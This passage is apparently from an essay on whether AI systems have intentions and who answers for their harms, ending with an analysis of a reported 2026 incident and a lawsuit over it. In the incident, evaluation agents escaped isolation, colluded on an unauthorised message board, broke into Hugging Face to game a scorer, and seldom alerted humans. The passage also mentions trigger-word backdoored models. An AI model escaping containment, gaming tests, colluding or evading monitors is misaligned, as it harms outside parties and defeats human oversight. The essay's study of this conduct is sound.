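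That state may be less than an intention. The paper suggests that the model compares the word with its earlier prediction of its own output, and people can predict their own actions without intending them, as Ed did when he expected to hit back. The model's predictions during its own turn do produce its words, which supports calling the state an intention. But a model can also predict what the user will write, and the paper leaves open how far models tie such states to the assistant character. One could test this by planting an unlikely word in the user's message and asking the model whether the user had meant it. If the same mechanism produced the answer, it would be detecting surprising words regardless of who was supposed to have written them.

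The researchers call the ability highly unreliable. They used only a few prompts, in an artificial situation that does not occur in training, and the patterns they injected may have had other meanings for the model. The intention, if it was one, also lasted only from one sentence to the next word.

Models also disown text in other ways. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines 596 replies in which models departed from words that researchers had planted. Some responded with remarks like "that's not me". When the planted words were in an earlier turn, most gave their own answer without comment. One model suspected interference because some spaces after commas were missing, and it usually punctuates properly. This is the method of Anscombe's detective, since anyone reading the text could have noticed the spaces. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that models trained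 further after the first stage recognise their own output. But in one of its tests, the instructions told the model to look for abrupt changes of style, which encourages it to use the detective's method.

### Whether trained values can be a system's own

Even if a model can recognise its own words, the values behind them may belong to the company that trained it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and lists several Claude models among its authors. During training, models use its principles to criticise and revise their own answers. Fortune (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that models need to understand why Anthropic wants them to behave in certain ways so that they can apply broad principles in new situations.

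One could call this manipulation, because Anthropic chooses the values, writes the reasons for them, and trains the model until it accepts both. If the model later agrees with the reasons, that is poor evidence that it has judged them for itself, since the training was meant to produce that agreement. Anthropic also makes money from models that behave as it wants.

The usual reply is that values can come from someone's parents and still become her own, just as the woman raised to be a doctor can make that purpose her own. Parents may teach a girl to be honest and give her reasons long before she can assess them. But they can't adjust her brain until she gives the right answers, and she also grows up among friends and teachers who disagree with them. A company has far more control over a model than any parent has over a child. This makes the charge of manipulation more serious, but it doesn't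 prove that the values can never become the model's own. Frankfurt's willing addict could make a desire his own even after someone else had given it to him.

It seems more useful to ask what the model can do with the reasons. If the girl understands that honesty matters because people rely on what she tells them, she can see that a misleading half-truth does harm and a surprise party doesn't. She can also notice when her parents break their own rule. A model that used its reasons like this in cases its training hadn't covered would have a better claim to call its values its own than one that only repeated them. A sceptic could attribute this ability to training too, but the girl's could equally be attributed to her upbringing.

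Human oversight is the hardest part of the document to reconcile with ownership. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current phase of development, and generally to put this first when its aims conflict. Anthropic's reason is that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. But if a model complied only while it found this reason convincing, the rule would not protect against a model with bad judgement. The commitment therefore has to hold even when the model disagrees, which makes it look imposed from outside.

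People do make commitments like this their own. A newly qualified surgeon may accept that a senior colleague can stop her mid-operation, even when she is certain she is right, because nobody has yet tested whether her certainty is reliable. She can argue with him, but she doesn't try to keep him from intervening. Unlike a model, she chose her profession and can leave it. Still, her case shows that someone can accept a limit for a reason and keep to it even when that reason feels unconvincing. A model with the same attitude could revise its views about what matters and object to being corrected, but it wouldn't try to prevent the correction.

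### Whether the owner survives a change of final goals

The robot that gives up deliveries at noon to keep the corridors quiet still has a parcel due at three. If its final goal makes it the agent it is, the agent that accepted the job no longer exists. The copies that Hao and Ho trained each took "I" to mean one of five things: the weights, the instance, the whole family of related models, the goal or the preferences. A copy that took itself to be its goal might expect to stop existing if that goal were replaced. But if training can change what a model takes "I" to mean, we can't settle who it is from its answers about itself.

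Beckmann and Butlin discuss the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron rod passing through the front of his brain. He had been responsible and well liked, but after the accident he became impulsive and difficult. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", yet the usual view is that he was still the same person. He had the same body, though sameness of body may matter less for language models. He also kept his memories. When a model changes character mid-conversation, the new character likewise has access to the beliefs and intentions formed under the old one. Beckmann and Butlin think this counts against the view that a new character is a new mind, but doesn't refute that view.

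Keeping an intention takes more than remembering the plan. The new employee knows everything on her predecessor's list, yet she can drop an item without changing her mind. If the robot still counts the three o'clock job as something it agreed to do, and looks for a good reason before dropping it, its change of goal hasn't separated it from the morning's decision. If it treats the entry as a stranger's note, the change has separated it from that decision, even though its hardware and model weights are the same.

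Some changes are too abrupt to count as an agent revising its goals. Researchers have trained models that switch from helpful to malicious behavior when a trigger word appears in their input, without any reasoning in between. Whether the result is a new agent or a damaged old one hardly matters, because no agent revised a goal. Revision requires the same agent to persist from the old goal to the new one. If the agent that wanted to make deliveries ceased to exist when the robot lost that desire, that agent did not revise its goal.

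## Who answers for what such a system does

Suppose the delivery robot is carrying an inhaler when it gives up deliveries to keep the corridors quiet. The inhaler never reaches the third floor, and the visitor who needed it spends two nights in hospital. When her sister asks who is responsible, she might mean who or what caused the missed delivery, who has to pay for it, or who deserves blame.

### Causing harm, paying for it and deserving blame

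The robot caused the delay whether or not it intended anything, just as a jammed lift could have. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a loss or accept some other penalty, and a company can be liable even if none of its staff did anything wrong. Blame requires wrongdoing. It would be fair to blame a manager who had read that these robots abandon urgent jobs and ignored the warning, but not a technician who serviced the robot correctly and had no reason to expect trouble.

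Even simple machines can be causally responsible. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) discusses a theory that counts a thermostat as a causally responsible agent, but he notes that people repair a faulty thermostat rather than condemn it. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who are also responsible for those acts. A small child who hits her brother may act wrongly without being morally responsible for it.

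### Whether the maker answers for a goal it never chose

When an ordinary machine does harm, it is often because someone designed it badly, misused it or failed to maintain it. A machine that learns can do harm that nobody intended or predicted, and the machine itself seems the wrong sort of thing to blame. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) credits a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias with naming this problem the *responsibility gap*. The gap is mainly in blame, since legislators can close a gap in liability by making the owner always pay, but they can't make someone blameworthy by passing a law.

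Goal revision seems to widen the gap in responsibility. If the robot had only learned a bad route to the third floor, it would still have been pursuing the company's goal. Instead it came to value quiet corridors above deliveries, which the company never wanted. Parents may also dislike a cause their adult daughter takes up, but they no longer answer for her because she answers for herself. If the robot can't answer for itself, nobody takes over that responsibility from its makers.

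The makers did choose to build a robot that could revise its goals. A zookeeper who leaves the lion's cage open can't predict which visitor the lion will attack, but he is to blame for taking the risk. Similarly, the makers seem to answer for a new goal if they could have foreseen harmful changes of that general kind and taken reasonable steps to prevent them. By this standard, goal revision can even make their position worse than drift would, because engineers who deliberately build in this ability should expect the robot to use it, while drift is more likely to surprise them.

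Some harm would still be nobody's fault. The engineers might have tested the robot for months and had good evidence that it would finish urgent jobs whatever it came to value. This gap in responsibility may also grow as the robot keeps revising its goals. The engineers might have predicted a liking for quiet corridors after one revision, but nobody could have predicted the robot's values after 50, although anyone could have foreseen that difficulty.

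### Accountability as commitment to norms

Fleig-Goldstein's proposal would allow some systems to answer for themselves. He thinks an agent is accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms, such as traffic laws or moral rules. Obeying a norm isn't enough, since a machine might obey it only while that is easy. Perfect obedience isn't necessary either, since an agent can be blamed for breaking a norm only if it has broken it.

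He tests for commitment by looking for *meta-reflection*, the capacity to keep doing as well as one's limits allow when those limits change. Suppose the norm is not to run into people, and the robot normally moves at walking pace and stops when its camera shows someone nearby. An experimenter smears the lens so that the robot sees only half as far. A robot with a fixed routine keeps the same pace and hits someone, while one with meta-reflection slows down or chooses wider corridors. If the experimenter then fits a better camera, the robot with meta-reflection uses the extra range to avoid people it would previously have noticed too late.

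Fleig-Goldstein claims that a system is committed to a norm if and only if it has this capacity with respect to the norm. The capacity is usually *bounded*, which means that some limits defeat it. If *B*(*x*) is the set of limits that defeat *x*'s commitment, then *x* is more strongly committed than *y* when

*B*(*x*) ⊂ *B*(*y*)

so that everything that defeats *x* also defeats *y*, and something else defeats *y* as well. A robot that hits people only in the dark is more committed to avoiding them than one that hits people in the dark and also when its battery is low. But neither of two robots is more committed if one fails only in the dark and the other only on a low battery.

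He thinks that language models already have weak commitments of this kind. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 was 7, OpenAI's GPT-3 might agree, whereas GPT-4 stuck to 6. This is thin evidence, because GPT-4 may simply have learned the sum more firmly, without changing its strategy in response to the user's pressure.

A system could pass the test without caring about the norm. Fleig-Goldstein considers a machine that recycles only to make people think it virtuous, so that it can mislead them later. He replies that it is still committed to recycling, as a subgoal of its plan to deceive. The robot, too, might avoid people only because it loses points for collisions. It would adapt to the smeared lens as well as a robot that cared about the norm, and the difference might show only if the sensor that recorded collisions broke. An experimenter can test for that, but there will always be conditions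 nobody has thought to test.

This objection is less damaging than it looks, because people can be accountable for breaking norms they don't care about. Some drivers keep to the speed limit only to avoid fines, and we still blame them when they speed, but we expect them to understand that the limit applies to them. Caring about the norm matters more to whether we should praise or trust them.

A bigger problem for the proposal is that its test doesn't measure understanding. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster that ordered its own bread would be committed to toasting, and that even a stream finding its way round rocks might be committed to reaching lower ground. He thinks such commitments are too weak, and their goals too limited, to make anything responsible. But the stream's commitment isn't obviously weak by his own measure, since it takes the best course open to it past almost any obstacle.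 The stream does lack any understanding that it ought to reach lower ground.

Goal revision causes a further difficulty. Fleig-Goldstein classifies failures by the limits that produce them. A driver who misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking dangerously has an excuse. One who misses it because she is upset about work deserves a ticket but can keep her licence. One who repeatedly drives drunk has shown that she isn't competent and should lose her licence. He thinks an agent that persistently can't adjust to a norm isn't blameworthy at all, although others may have to restrain it.

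Suppose the robot is committed to finishing urgent jobs but reasons its way out of that commitment at noon. By one o'clock it no longer has the capacity that made it accountable, so it seems to have escaped blame by changing its goal. But a nurse can't escape blame for abandoning a patient by ceasing to care about patients. The best solution is probably to hold the robot accountable for what it decided at noon, while it was still committed.

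### Whether responsibility needs richer inner states

Semler sets a higher standard. She argues that a moral agent must have mental states, though it needn't be conscious, and that a fully responsible agent also needs moral understanding. She thought the AI systems of the time lacked mental states and so couldn't act intentionally. Keshet similarly denies that language models can be responsible, because he thinks nothing they produce means anything to them.

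Fleig-Goldstein objects that nobody can reliably identify beliefs and desires inside a neural network, so a test that depends on finding them is useless in practice. He doesn't deny that responsibility may require such states. If it does, he thinks meta-reflection would reveal them, just as recalling a long list reveals a good memory without showing where in the brain it is. That may be true of sophisticated cases, but the stream example suggests that some systems can pass his test without any mental states.

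If Semler is right, no current system can fill the responsibility gap by being blamed. But she also argues that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to systems that aren't moral agents, even if their answers are accurate, because what should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour. People might deserve blame for delegating the decision, even if they couldn't have predicted what the system would decide.

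### What intent means in law

Courts have to decide cases while these disputes continue. The Model Penal Code, a model for American criminal law, distinguishes four mental states. They are easiest to see in a human courier who should be taking the inhaler upstairs:

| Mental state | What it requires | The courier |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person aims at the result | He hides the inhaler so that the visitor will suffer |
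| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that the result will follow | He goes to lunch, sure that she will collapse |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | He realises that she may be in danger and goes to lunch anyway |
| Negligence | The person fails to notice such a risk when a reasonable person would have noticed it | It never occurs to him that she might need it quickly |

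The legal categories of purpose and knowledge roughly match the distinction between intended and foreseen effects, but lawyers don't always keep the two apart. In tort law, a person can count as intending a harm he knew was substantially certain to follow, even if he didn't want it.

Judges and juries can't observe these states, so they usually infer them from conduct. Sometimes they don't need to establish the state at all. Gervais and Nay describe the Virginia case of *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man agreed in writing to sell his farm and later claimed he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and behaviour had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew or intended.

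### Treating a machine's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and has never simply described a person's mental state. They propose that courts sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without recognising the system as a person. A court would consider how far the system chose its own means, whether it kept pursuing its objective despite obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how dangerous the setting was. The answer could differ between areas of law, and responsibility would stay with the people or companies behind the system.

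Researchers ran two experiments to show that AI agents behave in ways courts would take as signs of intent in a person. In the first, an agent had to build a web server while the researchers introduced faults such as missing software and damaged settings. In 50 trials, it sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences. They always reached agreement, and they invented budget limits that weren't in their instructions.

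The first result is weak evidence about commitment in general, because the faults made the agent's task harder but gave it no reason to prefer a different one. The hostile emails in Arike and colleagues' investment test did give the agent such a reason. The second result is more useful to a court. If a company's agent lies about its budget, Gervais and Nay would treat the lie as the company's, because someone who delegates a decision normally bears the risk of how the agent makes it.

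This reasoning works less well when an agent changes its final goal. The robot that gives up deliveries shows much independence but very little persistence, so two of the five factors support opposite conclusions. The analogy to employees also creates a problem. An employer is generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work, but often not for what they do purely for their own ends. If a courier abandons his round to rob a shop, the victim can still sue the courier, but if the robot abandons its round for a purpose of its own, the same rule might release the company and leave nobody to sue. Courts could avoid this by holding companies liable for whatever their systems do, even after a change of goal.

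Some scholars would close such gaps by making AI systems legal persons. Gervais and Nay reject this because a court can't meaningfully fine or punish an AI system. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), also doubts the idea, because an AI agent may have no human officeholder whom courts can question, prosecute and replace. The law has long relied on such officeholders when recognising other nonhuman persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers.

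### Judging the people by an objective standard

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) assume that current AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do. They worry that if liability requires intent, companies could escape it by using AI for things that would make a human employee liable. They therefore want the law to use objective standards, under which liability depends on how someone ought to have behaved rather than on anyone's state of mind. These standards would apply to the people and companies that design, deploy and use the system, since Ayres and Balkin don't regard the programs themselves as responsible actors.

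Ayres and Balkin give copyright as one example. They suggest that courts could ask whether the AI company had made sufficient efforts to reduce the risk of infringement, instead of deciding in every case whether a particular output infringed someone's copyright. If the company had made sufficient efforts, its practices would count as fair use.

The two proposals often lead to the same result, because both hold people liable instead of punishing the machine. They can differ when a company has been careful. Suppose a firm tests its negotiating agent thoroughly, forbids it to lie and monitors its messages, but the agent still deceives a customer with an invented budget limit. The customer may have to bear the loss if the court asks only whether the firm took reasonable care, but the firm bears it if the court attributes the agent's deception to the firm. Ayres and Balkin could also make the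 firm bear the loss by choosing a stricter objective standard or by having the law ascribe an intention to the agent. Gervais and Nay report that Ayres and Balkin recognise the latter as another strategy. The choice then depends on who ought to bear the risk, which no discovery about the agent's inner states would settle.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks in an environment meant to be isolated. Some of them got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

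OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR had AI analysts label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts found that 97 showed an interest in the automatic scorer, for example in how it worked. This interest was the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents, while roughly 30 percent mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI's early account was that the agents wanted to steal solutions. The labels suggest a different motive, though METR didn't have time to check them closely.

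The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One agent's reasoning included the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. METR found that only a few agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

### What the agents intended

On Bratman's theory, there is a good case that many of these agents had intentions. They divided work, asked each other to wait, and let each other veto proposals. When one agent disappeared during a joint project, a teammate announced a countdown and waited for objections before taking over its job. Such arrangements are useful only if agents mostly stick to their agreements. But some ignored requests to wait, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Many also joined the attack with only a vague hope of finding something useful, so they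 may have been less settled on the attack than on their part in other projects.

On the account that ties intention to predicted outcomes, the test is whether an agent would still have attacked if it had been certain to get the information anyway. Nobody ran that test, but the agents' written reasoning suggests that many would have had no reason to attack. If so, they intended to get the information and intended the break-in as a means to it, whether they wanted details of the scorer or solutions to their tasks. On this account, it also does not matter that they were partly mistaken. They believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check.

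Those who think an agent can intend something only if outcomes can be good or bad for it would deny that these agents intended anything. Some of the agents wrote about sacrificing their own chance of success for the group, which sounds as if they had something to lose. A sceptic can reply that an agent may write such sentences even if nothing is good or bad for it.

The break-in isn't a clear case of goal revision. METR mostly describes agents searching for new ways to get a passing score. Some agents did help others when it brought them no benefit, and described this as altruistic. They might have adopted a new final goal, or they might have brought a habit of cooperating from training. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.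 Anyone who thinks an agent must be able to change its final goal to have intentions of its own would need to know which explanation is right, and the transcripts don't show this.

On Fleig-Goldstein's proposal, the agents might have had a weak commitment to staying within their assignment. One vetoed a plan to email an outside researcher because it considered the plan manipulative, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. But an impossible task and the example of their peers were enough to make most of them abandon the commitment. People don't usually accept "everyone else was doing it" as an excuse from an adult, but it is much less clear that an agent so easily led is competent enough to deserve blame.

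### How much of California's suit depends on the answer

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its work, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. He wants the court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

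The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI and blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. His argument is close to what Ayres and Balkin recommend, since it concerns what people knew and what precautions they took.

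The complaint describes the models as if they had intentions. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes a passage in which Bonta accuses them of cheating on tasks and trying to deceive monitors. METR's findings partly support this, since the agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but only rarely seemed motivated to hide anything from humans. If a judge decided that software can't deceive anyone, Bonta could describe the same behaviour in neutral words, and both of his claims would survive.

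The agents' apparent goals are still useful as evidence. If a company knows that its models keep looking for ways round obstacles, it has more reason to expect them to test the limits of their environment. To judge what the company should have expected, the court needs to know only how the models tend to behave.

If an AI system can form intentions, that might also help the defence. Someone else's deliberate act sometimes relieves a careless person of liability, as when a man leaves his gate open and a burglar uses it. OpenAI has said that the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed", and a defendant could argue that such agents are like the burglar. But this argument is weak if the safeguards were there to prevent exactly that kind of act. A security firm can't excuse an unlocked vault on the grounds that the thieves acted on purpose. The agents also differ from the burglar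 in that a court can't hold them liable and collect damages from them.

The suit depends much more on what OpenAI knew and when. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta alleges the company ignored or missed earlier signs of agents escaping. If staff knew before July about the message boards in training, the attack was easier to foresee. If they found the boards only afterwards, Bonta would have to show that they should have looked sooner. METR's investigation can't settle whether the safeguards were adequate because, as Greenblatt explains, that was outside its scope.

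By contrast, a criminal charge of deliberately breaking into Hugging Face's computers could depend on whether the agents intended anything. If no human at OpenAI had that purpose, a prosecutor would have to show that the agents did and attribute their purpose to the company, as courts do with employees. Gervais and Nay would advise against such a charge, because they think criminal guilt shouldn't rest on a machine's state of mind. They would look instead at whether people at the company had been reckless, which depends on the risks those people knew about when they started the test.
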